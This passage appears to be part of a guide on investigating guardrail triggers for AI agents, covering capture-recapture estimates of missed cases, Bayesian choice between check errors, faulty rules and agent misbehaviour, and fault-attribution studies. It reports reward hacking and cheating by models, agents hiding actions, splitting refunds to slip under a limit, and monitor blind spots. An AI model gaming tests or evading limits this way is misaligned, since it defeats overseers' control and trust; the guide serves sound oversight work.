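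total ≈ (found by one check × found by the other) / found by both

Here the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 cases. Together the two checks found 58 different cases, so about 42 remain undiscovered. With counts this small, the total could plausibly be from about 65 to 130.

The calculation assumes that whether one check finds a case has no bearing on whether the other does. If the checks share blind spots, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are another 100 cases in which the agent ran a script that left no trace in either the payment records or the conversation. Neither check can find them, so the counts are still 40, 30 and 12, and the estimate is still 100, although the true total is 200. The estimate is also too low if both checks mainly find blatant cases, because that increases the overlap. It is too high if the checks specialise in different things. If one looked mostly for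 overpayments and the other for leaked addresses, they might have only two cases in common, and the formula would give 600.

METR made a small comparison of this kind on runs of an older Claude model. Its search for unusually high scores found three real cases of reward hacking, and a language-model monitor found four. Two cases were on both lists, which implies a total of about six, one more than the five METR had found. This estimate is weak because the counts are so small and both methods probably tend to miss the same cases, such as an agent that tried to cheat, failed to raise its score and never described its plan. When METR read every o3 run on three groups of tasks, it found far more attempts to cheat than the high scores had revealed, because many attempts had failed.

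OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents flagged every case that employees reported, so the formula would put the number of missed cases at zero. The true number could be much higher, because employees are most likely to notice conspicuous behaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to flag. A random sample helps because it doesn't depend on what the monitor tends to flag or employees tend to notice. If reviewers find a case in the sample that both missed, they can look for others like it.

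## Reaching a verdict and repairing the right part

Tests of the check, the rule and the agent can produce findings that seem to conflict. For example, reviewers may agree that an agent broke a rule, while replays show that most other models would have broken it too. A finding helps an investigator choose between two verdicts only if it is more likely under one than under the other.

In this table, "expected" means that the finding would usually appear if the verdict were right, and "unlikely" means that it rarely would.

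| Finding | Check error | Faulty rule | Ambiguous rule | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful readers agree that the action obeyed the written rule | Expected | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| Careful readers split and quote the same words | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected | Possible |
| The operator wants such actions to go ahead | Expected | Expected | Possible | Ruled out |
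| Triggers stop after a clarification | Unlikely | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| Triggers continue after a clarification | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |
| Models from several companies do the same | Possible | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| Only this model does it | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |
| The agent hid what it had done | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
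| The rule fires often | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The agent apologises when someone accuses it | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The last two findings fit every verdict, so they don't help in choosing one. Hiding is strong evidence of a misbehaving agent because it is much less likely under the other verdicts, though many misbehaving agents don't hide anything.

If triggers continue after a clarification, the cause could be either an error in the check or unwanted behaviour by the agent. Clearer instructions to the agent won't change the result if the check misreads good conduct, which is one reason to test the check first.

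Triggers that stop fit three verdicts. The rule may still be faulty, as when the agent obeys the clarification and makes recall customers wait.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) sets a stricter standard for blaming an ambiguous rule. The agent must have relied on a specific clause, the clause must be ambiguous or silent on the point, and a competent human employee must be able to defend the same decision. Seven of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench met this standard, although the benchmark had counted departures from its expected answer as agent errors. Three models succeeded in 37% of their attempts at these tasks, compared with 51% on the rest. In one task, all 12 attempts failed because the models read a clause on compensation more strictly than the person who wrote the expected answer.

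### Combining two findings

Suppose the shop has ruled out a check error for a group of triggers. Of the similar cases it has already settled, 60% came from a faulty rule, 30% from an ambiguous rule and 10% from unwanted behaviour. These are the priors, the probabilities before any new evidence. The investigator then finds that the agent still breaks the rule after a clarification, and that no other model does so in the same position.

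Bayes' theorem multiplies each verdict's prior by the likelihood of each finding, which is the probability of seeing that finding if the verdict is right. Dividing each product by the sum of all three products gives the verdict's posterior, its probability after the evidence.

| Verdict | Prior | Persists after clarification | Only this model does it | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
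| Faulty rule | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.17 |
| Ambiguous rule | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.13 |
| Unwanted behaviour | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.049 | 0.70 |

Unwanted behaviour began as the least likely verdict and is now the most likely, but there is still a 30% chance that the specification is at fault. These results depend heavily on the estimated likelihoods and priors. If the two likelihoods of 0.1 should be 0.2, the posterior for unwanted behaviour falls to 0.54. If only 2% of such cases come from unwanted behaviour, with the other two priors at 65% and 33%, the posterior falls to 0.30.

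Now suppose the investigator rewords the clarification, replays the same case and sees the agent break the rule again. An agent that ignored one wording will probably ignore a similar one, whatever the reason. If the second replay's result was almost certain given the first, its likelihood is close to 1 under every verdict, and the posterior stays near 0.70. Entering it as a third finding, with the same likelihoods as the first, would raise the posterior to 0.94 by counting much of the same evidence twice.

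The original two findings may also share a cause. For example, the restored run may be too long for this model's context window but not for the other models', so only this model loses the clarification. The first finding alone gives a posterior of only 0.44, so an investigator who suspects a shared cause should look for it before multiplying.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one verdict is right. If a faulty rule and a misbehaving agent could both be involved, that combination needs its own row, prior and likelihoods.

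### How well people diagnose causes

People can often tell whether an alarm matters without knowing what caused it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from their own workplace and about five minutes for each. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so answering "false alarm" every time would have scored 67%.

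The analysts gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60 decisions. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers explained the suspicious traffic. Eleven analysts recognised the false alarm, but only one could explain it. An analyst can dismiss a false alarm without explaining it, but someone who has to repair a rule needs to know why the alarm was false.

More confident or experienced analysts did not reliably give better explanations. The three best performers compared several log fields and checked them against a database of what each machine was for. Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was available to them. The time limit may have made the written explanations worse, and the sample was small, with only 12 people at one centre.

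Experts also struggle to explain failures by AI agents. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts name the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The experts spent 84 hours on this and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps. Under its labelling rules, if one agent gives another an instruction that already contains the error and the second agent carries it out, annotators mark the instruction as the cause. They mark the second agent's step only if it introduced a decisive error of its own. Before discussion, pairs of annotators named the same responsible role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time.

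Agreement was higher in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), where all three annotators chose the same point of failure in 73.9% of 536 cases. They agreed less about what kinds of failure had occurred, with a kappa of 0.57.

Some of this disagreement may be legitimate. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% had all three votes, and 56.1% had just one. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The researchers therefore recommend ranking possible causes by how many reviewers name them. Ranking suits guardrail triggers too, since an operator can fix more than one cause.

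These studies don't directly test the choice between a faulty specification and a misbehaving agent. In the 2025 study, the experts had to name an agent, so they could not blame the operator's instructions.

MAST, a taxonomy of failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, includes specification faults. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks down MAST's failures as 41.77% specification issues, 36.94% misalignment between agents and 21.30% poor verification. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 after several rounds of refining the definitions. But the specification category also includes agents that disobeyed a clearly stated task or role, so 41.77% is not the share of failures caused by badly written instructions. An operator should not use it as the prior probability that a rule is faulty.

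### How well models diagnose causes

Automated diagnosis has improved since 2025, but it rarely finds the exact step where a real failure began. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program on labelled failures to rank the steps in a run by how likely each is to be the cause. LongRCA Bench includes its own method, RCTA, which uses a language model to pick out suspicious steps and compare them with earlier instructions.

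| Method | Failures | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Best method in the 2025 study | 184 real failures | 14.2% |
| RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,140 real failures from LongRCA Bench | 24.1% |
| RCTA with GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 of those failures | 30.0% |
| RecordRoute | 218 real failures | 27.1% |
| RecordRoute | 6,257 failures with planted errors | 90.9% |

The last two rows show the danger of testing a diagnostic tool on planted errors. RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the planted errors when Duan and colleagues hid the content words and the task, which suggests that planted errors leave traces in the wording or format that real ones may lack. On planted errors from agent frameworks missing from its training data, it found 49.0%, about as many as always naming the last step would find. It did better at making a shortlist, with the labelled step among its top three choices for 77.8% of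 another set of 126 real failures.

Models are better at naming who was responsible. The best result in the 2025 study was 53.5%, and RCTA with GPT-5.6 Sol reached 64.5% on its 200 failures. On the full LongRCA set, RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 51.1%, but always naming the most common culprit in each source would have scored 40.3%.

A stronger model does not help much. On the same 200 failures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step 27.0% of the time, three percentage points below GPT-5.6 Sol. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 did not consistently improve accuracy, and that some runs had several plausible points of failure. Since people often disagree about the step too, some of the answers scored as errors may be reasonable.

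Combining models from different companies seems to help. Such combinations ranked possible causes closer to the experts' rankings than repeated attempts by one model did, according to In and colleagues. An investigator could use several models to suggest where to look, then test the suggestions with replays.

### Matching the repair to the verdict

| Verdict | What to repair | Sign that the repair worked |
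|---|---|---|
| Check error | The code, the threshold or the information that the check receives | The harmless case in each matched pair passes and the harmful one still stops |
| Faulty rule | The written rule, then the check and the agent's instructions | Wanted actions go ahead and old harmful cases still stop |
| Ambiguous rule | The wording, after the operator has decided what it should mean | New reviewers agree with one another and with the operator |
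| Unwanted behaviour: honest mistake | The missing fact, or the tool that should supply it | The agent gets it right when the fact changes |
| Unwanted behaviour: manipulation | The route by which outside text reaches the agent or counts as approval | New forged messages fail |
| Unwanted behaviour: disregard | The model, its powers or its place in the system | Violations stay rare in new cases and long runs |

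When a rule is ambiguous, the operator can also have the tools enforce one reading. Cao found two gaps in τ²-bench's retail policy, but neither affected any of the 114 tasks, because the tools reject further changes once an order's status has changed. The airline tools enforce much less, but the airline policy is also more complicated, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two domains comes from the tools.

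Cao separates ambiguous policies from wrong answer keys. If the expected answer follows from one of several defensible readings of the policy, the benchmark's maintainers should tighten the policy or accept more than one answer. If it contradicts the policy under every reading, they should correct the answer and leave the policy alone. A guardrail's operator can use the same distinction to decide whether to rewrite a rule or repair the check.

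### When both are at fault

Repairing a faulty rule doesn't show that the agent behaved well. In some of the add-on packages that Li, Wen and colleagues tested, contradictory rules forced the agents to break one of them. But the agents did so without reasoning about the conflict, when they could have stopped and reported it. Rewriting the rules removes this conflict but doesn't change how the agents handle the next one.

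The investigator can write a separate verdict for each fault, naming the repair and the person responsible. After repairing the rule, the shop could test the agent with a different pair of conflicting instructions. If the agent again picks one without mentioning the other, the agent needs repair too.

In some mixed cases, the user's intentions conflict with the organisation's. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, users had approved the actions, but their organisations' policies forbade them. All five models lacked the relevant facts and broke policy in nearly every risky case, so replacing one with another would have made almost no difference. The organisation has to supply those facts and decide whether a user's approval can ever override its policy.

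### Revising a rule from past runs

Davide Dell'Anna, Mehdi Dastani and Fabiano Dalpiaz have studied how to use records of agents' behavior to revise norms, which are rules that software agents can break, often incurring a penalty. In *Runtime Norm Revision Using Bayesian Networks* (2018), a supervising program learns how obeying or breaking each norm relates to the system's overall objectives. If enforcing a norm doesn't seem to help, the program relaxes, strengthens or alters it. In a 2020 paper, they applied the idea to penalties. They tested both methods in traffic simulations.

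Applied to the refund shop, the method would start from a table like this one, with invented numbers:

| Refunds above 200 dollars | Good outcome when the agent waited for approval | Good outcome when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Products under recall | 10 of 50 (20%) | 33 of 35 (94%) |
| Other products | 390 of 400 (98%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| All products | 400 of 450 (89%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

The shop should add an exception for recalls and keep the rule for everything else. The first row shows that the rule does harm when a product is under recall, although the bottom row suggests leaving it alone. A guardrail that blocks every violation doesn't produce the outcomes needed to fill in the right-hand column, so the shop needs runs in which the payment went through, or a person who can judge what would have happened.

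The same researchers, with Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan, later developed a way to rewrite conditional prohibitions using past runs labelled by whether they served the system's objectives (*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2022). The revised norms separated good runs from bad ones more accurately than the originals. All these methods depend on the objective people choose. If the shop counted a fast payment as a good outcome no matter who received it, the data would favour abolishing approvals.

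*PolicyBank* (2026) leaves the written rule unchanged and uses past runs and developer feedback to revise the agent's interpretation of it. This avoids rewriting rules by hand, but the agent's interpretation may come to differ from the written rule. A reviewer who has only the written rule could then mistake correct behaviour for a violation.

Repairing cases one at a time can also produce contradictions. Cao found that the maintainers of τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench, had changed the tasks affected by ambiguous clauses but not the clauses themselves. Under the same clause, one task lets a customer upgrade a cheap ticket to change the flight, while another requires the agent to refuse. A sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any later ones.

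### Replaying old cases under the new rule

Before adopting a revised rule, the operator should run it on old triggers and on old harmful cases, including ones that triggered nothing. Suppose the shop has records of 35 recall refunds it wanted paid, 25 payments it wanted stopped, and 30 large refunds the agent split to stay under the limit.

| Rule | Recall refunds held (of 35) | Unwanted payments stopped (of 25) | Split refunds stopped (of 30) |
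|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Raise the limit to 500 dollars | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Exempt products on the official recall list | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Exempt them, and add up all refunds on an order | 0 | 25 | 30 |

If the shop replayed only the recall refunds, all three changes would look equally good. Replaying the unwanted payments as well would show the harm a higher limit would do, and replaying the split refunds would show a gap in the present rule.

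Stopping all 25 unwanted payments is limited evidence. Even if future cases resemble the old ones, up to 11% of such payments could get through, at 95% confidence.

Old records can't show how agents and customers will react to the new rule. Customers might start claiming that ordinary heaters are under recall, or an agent might learn to label difficult refunds as recall refunds. The shop can run the new rule in record-only mode alongside the old one, then read a random sample of payments after switching to the new rule.

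### Who gains from the verdict

The people who know enough to investigate a trigger often have a stake in the verdict. The rule's author looks better if the agent misbehaved, and the team that built the agent looks better if the rule was unclear. A manager responsible for the incident may prefer a check error, because then the agent did nothing that needs reporting.

These interests can affect the verdict even if nobody lies. In the Bayesian example, suppose the agent's developer runs both tests but reports only that no other model broke the rule. The posterior for unwanted behaviour is then 0.25, and a faulty rule becomes the most likely verdict at 0.43. Adding the omitted finding raises the posterior for unwanted behaviour to 0.70.

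An independent reviewer should report to neither team and have the full trace, the list of tests already run and the means to run more. Two reviewers can each write down a verdict, a reason and a proposed repair before they compare notes. Agreement on the verdict alone is not enough, because a correct verdict can rest on a wrong reason. The reviewers still need the operators to tell them what they wanted, and should get this in writing before the operators learn which verdict their answer would support.

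A fixed order of tests makes it harder to stop at the first convenient answer. Some evidence suggests that a set procedure also improves accuracy. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, tested one with ten junior security analysts. The procedure went through the alarm's relevance, related alarms, the context and the evidence of an attack. The five analysts who followed it were right in 92% of their assessments, compared with 82% for the other five. The whole difference came from alarms that deserved further investigation, where those who followed the procedure were right 88.6% of the time and the others 65.9%.

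The comparison was not randomised, and the group with the procedure had extra training. The correct answers came from a senior analyst who had helped design the procedure, which may have favoured the people who followed it. The study therefore gives only modest support for structure and did not test whether structure reduces the influence of self-interest.

If investigators test the check first, then the rule, then the agent, and stop at the first fault, they will blame the agent too rarely. They should decide in advance which tests to run and what each result would mean, then run all the tests and report every result.

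### Acting before the diagnosis is finished

An operator may need to limit the harm before it knows the cause. Suppose having staff approve every large refund costs the shop $400 a day, and a misbehaving agent would otherwise lose it $6,000 a day. If the approvals would prevent nearly all of that loss, they are worth their cost when the probability of misbehaviour is above 400 / 6,000, or about 7%. The prior of 10% exceeds this, so the shop should start the approvals before running any replays. Retraining or replacing the agent costs more and is harder to reverse, so it should wait for stronger evidence.

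Delay can also do harm. People with a dangerous heater need their refunds whatever the investigation finds, so a supervisor can approve those the same day. This is safer than loosening the rule for everyone before anyone has checked its purpose.

Before changing anything, the shop should save the traces and the current versions of the rule, the check and the agent. It should also record when the temporary measure began. If the agent can no longer pay large refunds by itself, the triggers will stop, and somebody who doesn't know about the measure could conclude that the fault is gone.
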